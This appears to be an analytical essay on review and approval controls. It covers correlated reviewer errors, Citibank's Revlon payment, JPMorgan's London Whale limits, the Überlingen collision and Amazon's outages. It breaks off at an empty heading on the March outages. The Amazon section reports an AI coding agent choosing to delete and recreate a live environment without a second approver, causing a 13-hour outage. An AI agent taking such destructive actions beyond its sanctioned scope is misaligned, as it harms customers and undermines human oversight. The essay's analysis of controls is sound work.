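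Each reviewer misses all of the shared fifth of errors and 10% of the rest, for an overall miss rate of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.28 × 0.28 = 7.84% of errors. Instead, both miss all of the shared fifth and 1% of the rest, which is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 20.8%. The difference of 12.96 percentage points is the covariance, and the ratio is 0.208 ÷ 0.0784, or about 2.65. The second reviewer misses 28% of all errors but 74% of those the first has missed.

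A third reviewer with the same belief would reduce the share that everyone misses from 20.8% to 20.08%, and adding more such reviewers could not bring it below 20%. If the three reviewers' misses were independent, the share would be 2.2%.

The table compares this pair with two alternatives. In the second row, the office replaces one reviewer with someone who checks differently and catches 90% of the errors that rest on the shared belief, but only 50% of the others. In the third row, the office keeps its original reviewers but trains its staff, so the shared belief accounts for 10% of errors instead of 20%.

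| Pair of reviewers | First misses | Second misses | Both miss, if independent | Both actually miss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same belief, a fifth of errors | 28% | 28% | 7.8% | 20.8% | 2.65 |
| Second reviewer checks differently | 28% | 42% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 0.51 |
| Same belief, a tenth of errors | 19% | 19% | 3.6% | 10.9% | 3.02 |

The replacement reviewer misses 42% of errors, compared with 28% for the one who left, but the pair now lets through less than a third as many errors as before. An office that chose its second reviewer by individual accuracy would have preferred the previous one and let more errors through.

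The third row shows that the ratio can mislead on its own. Training nearly halves the errors that get through, but the ratio rises from 2.65 to 3.02 because the rate expected if the reviewers erred independently falls even faster, from 7.8% to 3.6%. Two reviewers who approve everything have a ratio of exactly 1, even though they miss every error. The ratio indicates how much of the expected benefit of a second reviewer is missing, so an organisation should read it alongside the share of errors that both reviewers miss.

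Measuring either figure requires bad cases whose true answer somebody knows. These are usually seeded errors, which someone places in the queue as a test. If the person who writes them shares the mistaken belief, they will not think to plant an error that depends on it. In the example, the test would then contain only the other errors, each reviewer would miss 10%, both would miss 1%, and the ratio would be a reassuring 1. Ghanem acknowledges that the measure is only as good as its test cases. It seems sensible to take some of these from past incidents and the software's manual, or to have an outsider write them.

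### What lowers the ratio

Giving the second reviewer different information is often the easiest remedy. Citibank's team already had such information. At about 5:30 p.m. it had sent the lenders statements that mentioned only interest, and Revlon had sent the bank only enough money to cover the interest. An approver who compared either with the total about to leave the bank, roughly $902 million, would almost certainly have noticed the problem. A fund administrator for HPS, one of the ten managers that kept the money, made such a comparison early the next morning and wrote to HPS, surprised that Citibank's statement did not mention the principal.

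Using different methods of checking can help even when reviewers have the same information. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the earlier model to programs developed by different methods. They found that this makes joint failures less likely, and that in theory the versions can fail together less often than independent ones would, as the pair in the table's second row does. Two people who both read the same payment screen to judge whether it looks right are using the same method. Instead, one might check the fields against the manual, line by line, while the other runs the transaction in a test copy of the system and sees where the money goes.

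The third remedy is for the second reviewer to record a judgement before seeing the first reviewer's. At Citibank, each email gave the next person the answer. Ghanem proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that a person's errors will coincide more with a machine's if the person sees the machine's verdict first. His indirect evidence includes a study by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people relied less on a machine when they had to form a view before seeing its answer. The same probably holds between two people, though neither work settles it.

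Recording the three reviewers' judgements separately would not by itself have prevented Citibank's mistaken payment. Separate recording stops reviewers from copying one another, but these three already believed the same thing, and each would have written that the principal was going to the wash account. Requiring the approver to write down how much money was about to leave the bank would have been more useful. He would have written $7.8 million, and simple software could have compared that with the $902 million in the queue and blocked the payment.

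It matters whether software blocks a mistake or only warns about it, as another part of the same banking group found in May 2022. A trader at Citigroup Global Markets in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, which created a basket worth $444 billion. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader checked the value, but a price feed was down and the field showed the typed number again with a minus sign. A single pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with 18 lines visible at a time. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, explains that 65 of these were "hard" blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were "soft" blocks, which a trader can dismiss. The trader dismissed all the soft blocks together without scrolling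 through them. A last pop-up gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". This time the amount was on the screen, but the person who had just made the mistake still decided whether to proceed. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders whatever the trader believed, so in that respect they worked like an approval gate. The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest, and it lost $48 million. A hard block on the basket's total value, which the firm's New York desk had used since 2013, would have stopped the whole order. The London desk had only a soft block on total value and added a hard one eleven days later.

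## JPMorgan's 2012 trading losses: exceptions to risk limits and the rules on independent challenge

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio that had repeatedly exceeded its risk limits. Several of the people who should have challenged the traders worked for the same office as them, whereas Citibank's three approvers had nothing to gain from their mistake.

That office was the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely investors think companies are to repay their debts. In the first three months of 2012, the portfolio's net notional size, roughly the amount of debt the contracts covered, grew from $51 billion to $157 billion. Rival traders noticed, and in April the press nicknamed the man behind the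 trades the London Whale.

Two reports published in 2013 give the fullest accounts of the losses. One came in January from a task force of the bank's own managers. The other, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, came in March from the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

### What a value-at-risk limit measures

Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period, at a chosen level of confidence. JPMorgan used a period of one trading day and a confidence level of 95%. A VaR of $95 million meant that the bank expected to lose more than $95 million on about one trading day in twenty. If L is the next day's loss, VaR is the smallest amount v for which P(L > v) ≤ 0.05.

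One common method is to take the market's movements on, say, each of the last 200 trading days and calculate the gain or loss each would cause on today's positions. The tenth-largest loss is roughly the 95% VaR. This figure doesn't show how large the nine worse losses could be. It also depends on the model, so two competent analysts can reach different figures for the same positions.

A VaR limit is a ceiling on this estimate. In early 2012, the limit was $95 million for CIO and $125 million for the whole bank. An office over its limit can sell positions until the estimate falls, ask for an exception that raises the limit, or change the model. In January, CIO's breach led to both a higher limit and a new model.

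### A higher limit and a new model

From 16 January, CIO's positions pushed the whole bank over its limit for four trading days in a row. Staff asked Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the new chief risk officer, to raise the bank's limit to $140 million until 31 January. According to the request, CIO had developed a better model that would cut its own VaR by 44%, to $57 million. Both approved the increase by email.

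The exception was well specified, with senior approvers, a fixed amount and an expiry date. But the main remedy proposed was a new model for measuring the risk, which would bring CIO back within its limit even if it sold nothing. The expiry date also became a deadline for the people checking the new model.

The Model Review Group, a team outside CIO that had to approve such models, approved this one on 30 January, the day before the higher limit expired. CIO's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million.

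The new model loosened control far more than the exception, in which Dimon and Hogan had raised the bank's limit by 12%. If the new model gave half the old figure for any given position, a CIO limit of $95 million would allow positions that the old model put at $190 million, effectively doubling the limit even though nobody had asked for a higher one. COSO's concern about changes to an agent's confidence threshold applies equally to changes in the formula for the number compared with the threshold. Anyone who must approve a higher limit should probably also have to approve changes to how staff calculate the figure it applies to.

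Part of the fall came from a mistake in the model, which ran on a series of spreadsheets. Staff copied data between them by hand, and one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change of 10 by the average, 105, gives 9.5%, while dividing it by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. The error made markets look about half as volatile as they were. The bank's task force could not establish how much this lowered the VaR, because it was unclear whether the error affected every instrument and because other changes partly offset it.

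A back-test, which compares a model's estimates with actual daily losses, can reveal a problem of this size. If daily results follow a normal distribution and the true VaR is $132 million, losses would exceed an estimate of $66 million on about 21% of days. Over 60 trading days, that would mean about 12 breaches instead of the three expected if the estimate were accurate. The Model Review Group approved the model after only limited back-testing. In May the bank returned to the old model, and its figure for CIO's average first-quarter VaR rose from $67 million to $129 million.

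### More than 330 breaches

The bank used five measures to track CIO's risk: VaR, a stress test, loss advisories and two measures of what would happen if credit spreads widened. A credit spread is the extra interest that investors demand for lending to a risky borrower. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of CIO's limits and advisories between 1 January and 30 April 2012, and the portfolio breached all five measures.

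There were about 82 trading days in those four months, so the 330 breaches averaged about four a day. A limit that stays exceeded can produce a new report every day, so 330 breaches need not mean 330 separate decisions. By mid-April CIO was more than 1,000% over its limit on one of the two spread measures. Some staff argued that this measure was misleading. They may have been right, but that was a reason to replace the measure or formally suspend it, and to record who made the decision. Leaving it in force and exceeding it for months made the other limits look optional too.

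Reports of the breaches went to traders, risk staff and managers. The subcommittee concluded that the breaches were "largely ignored or ended by raising the relevant risk limit". On 23 March, after most of the portfolio's growth, Ina Drew, who ran CIO, told the traders to stop trading.

A temporary exception needs a rule for what happens if the problem outlasts it. For example, a breach could go to a more senior person after five days, who would have to order a reduction or sign a new limit and give a reason. This would replace four daily notices with one decision. An AI agent that keeps reporting the same breach to the same manager has the same problem as CIO's risk reports, but can produce many more reports.

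### Who was supposed to challenge the traders

Peter Weiland, CIO's most senior risk officer until January 2012, in practice reported to Drew, whose business he was supposed to check. He had only a "dotted line" to the bank's chief risk officer, a secondary reporting line that usually carries less influence over pay and prospects. In January, the bank gave CIO its own chief risk officer, Irvin Goldman, who reported to Hogan as well as Drew. But Goldman came from within CIO and had little experience in risk management. According to the task force, he was still learning the job while the traders were building their positions.

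The task force also found that some of CIO's risk managers did not feel independent enough to ask hard questions or take their concerns to the bank's central risk staff. CIO's risk committee, where such questions might have come up, met only three times in 2011, and nobody from outside CIO regularly attended.

A separate valuation control group checked the prices that traders put on their positions. The group was part of CIO's finance staff, whose chief reported to Drew and, secondarily, to the bank's chief financial officer. Essentially one employee in London tested this portfolio's prices at the end of each month.

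From January, the traders increasingly priced positions away from the middle of the range that dealers quoted, choosing prices that made their losses look smaller. By 16 March, a trader's own spreadsheet showed a difference of $432 million from mid-range prices. The valuation group allowed a tolerance around each price, which made the practice hard to catch. Suppose a portfolio has 100 positions with a tolerance of $4 million each, and a trader overstates every one by $3 million. All 100 pass, even though the portfolio is worth $300 million less than reported. As with split purchases, checking each item separately misses a problem that is visible in the total.

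Banks on the other side of the trades had the opposite interest, and they disputed JPMorgan's prices. By April these disputes amounted to about $690 million. In July JPMorgan restated its first-quarter net income, lowering it by $459 million.

One way to separate failures of independence from failures of capacity is to ask whether the same reviewer would have done better with a different boss or with twice the time. A different boss would probably have helped Weiland's team most, because its members could see the breaches but some felt unable to press the matter. More time and skilled help would have done more for the new model, whose developer had never built a VaR model before and did not get the support he asked for. Neither change would have been enough for the valuation group, because a second tester applying the same tolerance to each price would have passed the same prices.

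The table also includes the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the government agency that supervised JPMorgan's main bank.

| Reviewer | Reported to | Capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIO's risk officers | In practice, the head of CIO; from January 2012, also the bank's chief risk officer | Too few staff, some without the necessary skills | Breaches continued, or ended with a higher limit |
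| CIO's valuation group | CIO's finance chief, who reported to the head of CIO | Essentially one tester for this portfolio | Accepted prices that favoured the traders |
| Model Review Group | Managers outside CIO | Little time before the higher limit expired | Approved a model with a serious error |
| OCC | Nobody at the bank | Examiners had the whole bank to cover | Received reports of breaches but did not investigate them |

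### The bank's account and the Senate's

The two reports agree on many of the facts. As early as July 2012, JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) said that CIO's judgement and execution in the first quarter were poor, as was its record of raising problems with senior managers. The reports differ more on what went wrong with the limits. The task force thought they were too coarse because none applied specifically to the credit portfolio, while the subcommittee thought that people had disregarded plenty of warning from the existing limits.

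I put more weight on the subcommittee's explanation, because finer limits would have produced more breach reports for the same people to ignore. But the task force's point still matters, because CIO's overall limits also covered a much larger pool of ordinary investments.

The task force and the subcommittee also disagree about motive. The task force blamed the new model's faults on poor development and a hurried review. It found some evidence that the Model Review Group had sped up its work under pressure to end the breach, and thought this might have made the group more willing to overlook flaws. The subcommittee put more weight on internal emails that linked the new model to a lower VaR and lower capital requirements. It also accused the bank of misinforming investors and regulators. The bank denied intending to mislead anyone, but in September 2013 it admitted breaking securities law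 and paid about $920 million to settle with four regulators in the US and Britain.

The task force was a reviewer with a conflict of interest, because its members were managers who worked for Dimon. But outside lawyers assisted them, and a committee of the board followed their progress. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, noted that the report described its views on Dimon as "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". The report's main criticism of him was that he "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told".

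The task force was much harder on CIO. JPMorgan Chase told investors that the task force and the board's committee had already recommended many of the actions in its January 2013 settlements with the Federal Reserve and the OCC. The same reviewers could evidently be thorough about colleagues below them even though they were gentle with the man above them, so whether a reviewer is independent enough depends on whose conduct is in question.

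### Effective challenge in 2011 and 2026

The Federal Reserve and the OCC had already issued guidance in April 2011 on how banks should check their models. The Federal Reserve's version is called SR 11-7. The guidance applied to the VaR model but not to decisions about trading limits or the pricing of positions, though its account of independence is useful for those as well.

Its central idea was "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective, informed people who could get a model changed. This depended on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives were stronger when the challengers were separate from the developers and the bank's pay and culture supported challenge. Influence came from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers. As a rule, the people who validated a model (tested whether it worked and was fit for its purpose) should not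 have developed it, used it or had a stake in the result.

The 2011 text said independence should be "judged by actions and outcomes", and described separate reporting lines as only one way to support it. Developers could do some of the validation themselves if an independent party critically reviewed their work.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, attributes the change to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

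The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the principle of effective challenge. Challengers need expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and the standing and influence to bring about change. But the guidance no longer explains in general terms how pay, culture and separation from developers produce that independence. Instead, under the guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". It covers incentives more briefly, citing misaligned incentives between model developers and validators as an example of a conflict of interest.

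| | 2011 text (SR 11-7) | 2026 text (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| What challengers need | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, sufficient independence, standing and influence |
| Where independence comes from | Separation from development, no stake in the result, and supportive pay and culture | Largely for each bank to work out, with clear roles and attention to conflicts of interest |
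| How to judge validation | By how critically people review the model, including what they find and what managers do about it | By the rigour and effectiveness of the review |

The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the 2026 guidance, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. Banks therefore have more freedom to decide what counts as sufficient independence, and examiners are less likely to question their decisions before something goes wrong.

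### Both approaches against the facts of 2012

The best argument for looking at reporting structure is that anyone can do it in advance. An examiner visiting JPMorgan in December 2011 could have learned in an afternoon, without knowing anything about credit derivatives, that CIO's risk officer reported to the head of CIO and that the people checking the traders' prices reported to her finance chief. The rigour of a review is harder to observe, particularly for an outsider, and a reviewer who fears for their job may do a rigorous analysis and then keep quiet about it.

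A focus on rigour avoids a different problem, which is that a bank can set up a separate validation department with an impressive reporting line but staff who know too little to find errors. Good modellers are scarce, and in a small bank the only person able to spot an error may work beside the person who made it. If supervisors give too much credit for separation, banks may spend money on separate departments when more testing would do more good.

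Each approach identifies a weakness that the other could miss. The Model Review Group was outside CIO, so it would have passed a simple test of structure, but it approved the faulty model. Recalculating a few values by hand would have shown that the formula was dividing by the wrong number. The OCC was even more independent, but it did not follow up the reports of breaches. Both cases support the 2026 text's view that structure does not make a review good.

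The experience of CIO's risk officers supports the 2011 guidance, which treats reporting lines as only one support for independence. The officers had the breach reports, so better analysis would have added little, but some of them did not feel able to challenge Drew's traders. Giving Goldman a reporting line to Hogan in January 2012 did not solve this quickly, as the guidance would lead one to expect. Goldman had worked for Drew, and he lacked the experience and time in the job to have much influence over the traders.

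The Model Review Group's failure was also partly about influence, because its members were under pressure to finish before a deadline that CIO's breach had created. A rigorous reviewer must be able to say the model is not ready and leave the office in breach until it is. I think this favours the 2011 text overall, because it covered competence as well as incentives and authority, and already warned against judging independence by structure alone. The 2026 sentence on rigour is accurate, but a bank could use it to defend a reviewer who depends on the people under review.

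The 2026 text generally calls for validation before a model's first use. A further difficulty is that it lets a bank with an urgent business need start earlier if the bank pays closer attention to the model's limitations, tells the people affected and adds suitable controls. CIO could have described its breach as such a need. A sensible control would have been to report the old and new VaR figures side by side for a few months and keep applying the limit to the higher one. Managers would have seen $132 million next to $66 million and had a reason to ask why they differed. CIO would also have had less to gain from a quick approval.

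A bank could also test rigour in advance by giving its reviewers a model with a deliberate error, such as a formula that divides by a sum instead of an average. If they miss the error, the bank needs better reviewers or needs to give them more time. If they find it but approve the model anyway, the problem is more likely to be their authority or incentives.

Banks have to decide most of this for themselves when they use AI agents. The 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving" (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). A bank's existing risk management should guide its controls for them, and in April the agencies said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI. The guidance still covers traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI. If a bank today used an agent to monitor trading limits and draft requests for exceptions,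 the guidance would therefore apply to the bank's VaR model but not to the agent.

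## The 2002 Überlingen collision: conflicting instructions and one controller on duty

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were on crossing paths at the same height near Überlingen, on Lake Constance in southern Germany. An automated system told the Tupolev's crew to climb, and an air traffic controller told them to descend. The two flight crews had 36 seconds to respond, whereas JPMorgan's managers had months to respond to their risk reports. The Tupolev's crew descended, the Boeing descended too, and the collision killed all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

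The fullest account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's aircraft accident bureau. It describes a pure operations conflict, in which the Tupolev's crew could not obey both instructions and neither the controller nor the pilots had anything to gain from a wrong choice.

### How the onboard system coordinates two aircraft

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a traffic alert and collision avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. Each unit interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, which report their height, and recalculates every second how long it will be until its own aircraft and the other are closest. At cruising height, it warns the crew of traffic when about 48 seconds remain. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, usually an instruction to climb or descend.

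The two units coordinate, so if one crew hears "climb", the other hears "descend". The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so TCAS instructed it to descend and the Tupolev to climb, to keep their paths from crossing. The design assumes that pilots react within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute.

Each crew hears only its own advisory. The controller hears neither, and learns of one only if a pilot reports it by radio.

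### The final minute

The controller worked in Zurich for Skyguide, the Swiss company responsible for this part of German airspace.

| Seconds before impact | Boeing | Tupolev | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic | Has no sign of either warning |
| 43 | Flies level | Hears the controller's instruction | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
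| 36 | TCAS: descend. The captain obeys | TCAS: climb, just as the crew starts to descend | Finishes speaking |
| 29 | Descends | Acknowledges and keeps descending | Repeats the instruction, then gives the wrong direction for the Boeing |
| 22 | TCAS: increase descent | Descends | Turns to another aircraft soon afterwards |
| 13 | Reports a "TCAS descent" by radio | Does not react to the report | Does not hear the report |
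| 8 | Descends | TCAS: increase climb | Is busy with the other aircraft |
| 0 | Collides at 34,890 feet | Collides at 34,890 feet | Learns of it from the radar screen |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS advisory to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down." The copilot mentioned the advisory again eight seconds before the impact. He had the information he needed to challenge the instructor effectively but little standing to do so, because he had no assigned duties on that flight.

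The collision would have been avoided if everyone had followed the same source, whether TCAS or the controller. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first TCAS advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had obeyed them. The BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also directed the Boeing to descend.

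Suppose that in such a conflict each crew independently follows TCAS with probability p and otherwise follows the controller. The probability of the dangerous combination, in which the Boeing's crew follows TCAS and the Tupolev's follows the controller, is p(1 − p). This is 25% if p is 0.5 and 9% if p is 0.9. It is zero only if crews always follow TCAS or always follow the controller. Leaving the choice to pilots, even good ones, therefore creates a risk that a rule to always follow the same source would avoid.

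### One controller at two workstations

For several minutes, a person could have resolved this conflict. The Tupolev's crew first called Zurich five minutes and 21 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were about 64 nautical miles apart and already at the same height. For the next three and a half minutes, an ordinary instruction to descend would have preserved the required separation. The controller gave his instruction one minute after that period ended.

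The night roster had two controllers and two assistants, who were not qualified to control traffic. It had once had three controllers, so that two could work while the third rested. A staff shortage reduced the number to two, but controllers still took long rests when traffic was light. Managers had known about this for years and tolerated it. At about 21:15 UTC, twenty minutes before the collision, the second controller went to a lounge out of earshot. He would normally have returned in the early morning, unless someone telephoned him.

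The remaining controller had to plan ahead for conflicts, give the radar instructions and cover some of the duties of the supervisor and the technical system manager. He then also had to guide a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen from the adjacent workstation, which had a different radio frequency and a radar screen set to a different scale. Zurich's manual required a controller's undivided attention for such an approach, so under its rules the work required at least two people.

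The controller had to handle two aircraft from one desk and a third from another. The BFU thought one controller could generally manage three aircraft, but the number was a poor guide to his capacity when he had to work at two desks. In 2003 the BFU recommended at least two controllers on active duty at all times, a third for approaches to Friedrichshafen unless another unit took them over, and more to cover breaks. The roster fell short of this standard even before anyone went to rest.

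### What the maintenance removed

That night, technicians were changing how the centre divided its airspace, and their work affected several supports that might have made up for a missing colleague.

| Support | State before the collision (times in UTC) |
|---|---|
| Second controller | Resting since about 21:15 |
| Supervisor | Off duty since about 21:00 |
| Conflict alert on the radar screen | Unavailable from about 21:13 |
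| Audible conflict alert | Working; sounded 32 seconds before impact, and nobody noticed it |
| Direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres | Off from 21:23 until 55 seconds before impact |
| Backup telephone system | Faulty |

The alert on the screen would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, nearly two minutes before the controller acted. Controllers at the neighbouring German centre in Karlsruhe did get an alert from their own system 128 seconds before impact. They tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. After the lines came back, three of their calls reached the controller's desk, but he didn't answer. The BFU thought it very probable that he ignored the ringing because nobody had told him the telephones were working again.

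The controller himself had agreed to give up some of these supports. When technicians asked to switch his radar to a fallback mode, he did not know that this would disable the alert on the screen. He first refused to release the telephone lines because he needed them. A few minutes later the departing system manager asked again, told him the lines would be back in about 15 minutes and mentioned the backup system, and he agreed. The estimate was accurate, but the backup did not work when he tried to call Friedrichshafen.

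Approving the removal of such safeguards one at a time makes each removal look safer than it is. Suppose that a second controller, an alert and a call from a neighbouring centre each catch 90% of the conflicts that the first controller overlooks, and that their misses are independent. Together they miss 0.1% of those conflicts. Removing one safeguard raises this to 1%, which might be tolerable for a quarter of an hour, but removing all three raises it to 100%. Whoever approves removals therefore has to approve the combination, and needs a list of the safeguards that will still be working.

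Zurich already had something close to such a list in its rules for operating with a single controller, which the BFU (2004) published in an appendix. The rules required working radar and communications, an operational alert on the screen and a supervisor who often checked the traffic, and they barred visitors from the sector. Nobody applied them to the night shift because it did not officially count as single-controller operation, and conditions that night did not meet several of them.

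The centre had also had a warning in May 2001, when the same controller let two aircraft come too close while working alone. The company responded by adding a scale bar to the radar screens to help controllers judge distances, but the fallback mode also removed that bar.

A second system manager and a member of management who was liaising with the technicians were in or near the control room and might have helped, but nobody had explained their roles to the controller. The company's safety unit had not heard about the work, so it did not assess the risk. Skyguide accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

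Organisations that rely on approval gates can lose review capacity in the same way. A software update may disable the screen where reviewers see the evidence in the same week the deputy is on leave. It is safer to stop or slow the automated work by default until someone has checked what review capacity remains. The BFU recommended a visible sign at the workstation when the alert was unavailable and a sound that continued until the controller acknowledged it, and both would suit other review tools.

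### Which instruction has priority

Before the collision, pilots could find support for following either the advisory or the controller. ICAO (2002), the United Nations' aviation agency, pointed out that its 1997 training objectives already told pilots to follow the advisory if a controller contradicted it. But the Tupolev's manual described controllers' instructions, along with visual lookout, as the most important means of avoiding collisions, though it also prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory. A FlightGlobal commentary interpreted ICAO's rules as giving precedence to the controller.

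The Boeing pilots' simulator exercises had not included a TCAS advisory that contradicted a controller, and the Tupolev's crew had received no simulator training with TCAS.

On 30 August 2002, ICAO asked governments to act urgently so that pilots would follow advisories and never manoeuvre against them, even if a controller told them to. It reasoned that a controller who does not know about an advisory may unintentionally contradict it. ICAO then consulted governments on strengthening its operating procedures and adding a new standard for airlines. Under the European Union rule quoted in *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA*, pilots must respond to an advisory immediately and in the direction it indicates, even if this conflicts with the vertical part of a controller's instruction. They may decline only if following it would endanger the aircraft.

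A rule that pilots always follow the controller would also have been consistent, but harder to apply. TCAS often issues an advisory because the controller has not noticed the conflict, in which case there is no instruction to follow. Controllers also have older information. FlightGlobal, reporting on a safety notice to pilots, says to trust the onboard system first because controllers' radar updates more slowly and less accurately. In Zurich, the radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds.

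The Tupolev's crew also had no time to ask which instruction to follow. The controller's first instruction took nearly eight seconds to say. If the question and answer had each taken eight seconds, with a wait of up to 12 seconds between them for a fresh radar picture, the exchange could have taken 28 of the crew's 36 seconds. At 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second, the aircraft could then have climbed at most 200 feet in the time left. If the crew had reacted within five seconds, it could have climbed up to 775 feet. Both figures are too high, because an aircraft needs time to reach that rate.

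The same comparison can help an organisation decide which conflicts to send to a person. The hospital's anaesthetist has minutes to choose between two claims on a theatre, which is enough time to ask about the patients. If two programs send opposite commands to one machine, or two automated software changes collide, as at Amazon in 2025, the damage may be done before a reviewer has read the alert. For such conflicts, someone should decide beforehand which command prevails and make sure everyone involved knows. A person should still review a conflict earlier if it develops slowly, as one did over Überlingen for more than three minutes.

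The priority rule places the main duty on the pilots, who alone receive both instructions. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the earlier clearance. This works only if the controller hears the report. The Boeing's crew reported their advisory 23 seconds after receiving it, as soon as the frequency was free, but the controller missed the report because the Airbus was calling on the other frequency. The BFU therefore recommended that aircraft transmit advisories to controllers automatically.

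### When the automated system is wrong

A fixed rule will sometimes give priority to bad advice, and the collision supports this objection. TCAS can reverse an advisory, but the version on board could do so only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft descended almost level, so the system kept directing the Boeing to descend towards an aircraft that was also descending.

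Part of the response was to correct TCAS. According to Eurocontrol's simulation, a modification that engineers had developed before the accident would have reversed the system's instructions, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had complied. *Follow the TCAS RA*, from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, explains that version 7.1 later addressed the problems with reversals, although some airspaces still allowed older versions.

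The rule also leaves pilots limited discretion. The text that ICAO proposed after the collision for its *Procedures for Air Navigation Services — Aircraft Operations* lets them keep their "best judgement and full authority". Under the EU rule, a pilot who cannot climb safely may refuse to climb but may not descend instead. If the refusal is a mistake, the other aircraft's manoeuvre can still separate the two, but descending could cancel out that manoeuvre.

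It used to be more widely accepted that pilots could disregard an advisory if they saw the other aircraft. Crew members on both aircraft saw the other one that night, but they could not judge its height or path in the dark. IFALPA now wants pilots trained to follow the advisory even when they believe they can see the other aircraft.

Russia objected to some of the BFU's conclusions. It argued that the Tupolev's crew could not have climbed, because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had reported traffic above them. That may explain why they kept descending, but their first TCAS advisory to climb came about 16 seconds before the controller's report, when they had barely left their cruising height. Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew had heard the controller's instructions to the Tupolev and could have avoided the collision. The captain probably heard them, but he was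 flying alone while his copilot returned to his seat, and his own advisory began during the last second of the controller's first message. If he had climbed because he expected the Tupolev to keep descending, and its crew had then obeyed TCAS, he would have hit it.

Pilots can question TCAS advice after the event. IATA, the airlines' trade association, advises airlines to have pilots report TCAS events and problems, to analyse the reports and to monitor advisories using recorded flight data.

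## Amazon's 2025 and 2026 outages: approving changes made with AI tools

Unlike the pilots over Überlingen, engineers who change a live computer system usually have time to ask a colleague first. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let an AI coding agent called Kiro change a live system without a second person's approval. A tool that customers use to track their cloud costs then stopped working for 13 hours in part of mainland China. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had a much larger outage after someone made a change without formal approval.

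### The Kiro outage

Four people familiar with the December outage described it to the Financial Times for *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026). According to the article, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Employees said Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers operating them. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, although they normally would have.

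Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, not AI. Someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), and Amazon said the same error could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The company said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second AI-related incident had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

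In both accounts of the December outage, the agent's permissions were too broad. The accounts differ on whether it mattered that an AI was using them. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but a person might have been less likely to try. In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, said that an agent asked to upgrade a database can become fixated on deleting and recreating it (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it has not published error rates that would let outsiders check.

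Amazon also said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting. But that request goes to the engineer using the tool, so it does not provide segregation of duties. The Verge reported in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people to push changes. Amazon seems to have had a two-person rule that the software did not enforce for this role.

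After the outage, Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use. The Stack noted that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. The reviewer could therefore be a teammate working to the same deadline as the person requesting access.

By June, Amazon had also given each agent its own identity, so the logs record an agent's actions separately from its operator's. This makes an incident easier to trace, but only narrower permissions would stop the agent from deleting something. Brandwine said agents chose safer alternatives when their instructions explained why an action would cause an outage. Such explanations are useful, but they still rely on the agent to choose the safer action.

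### The March outages and the disputed sign-off rule

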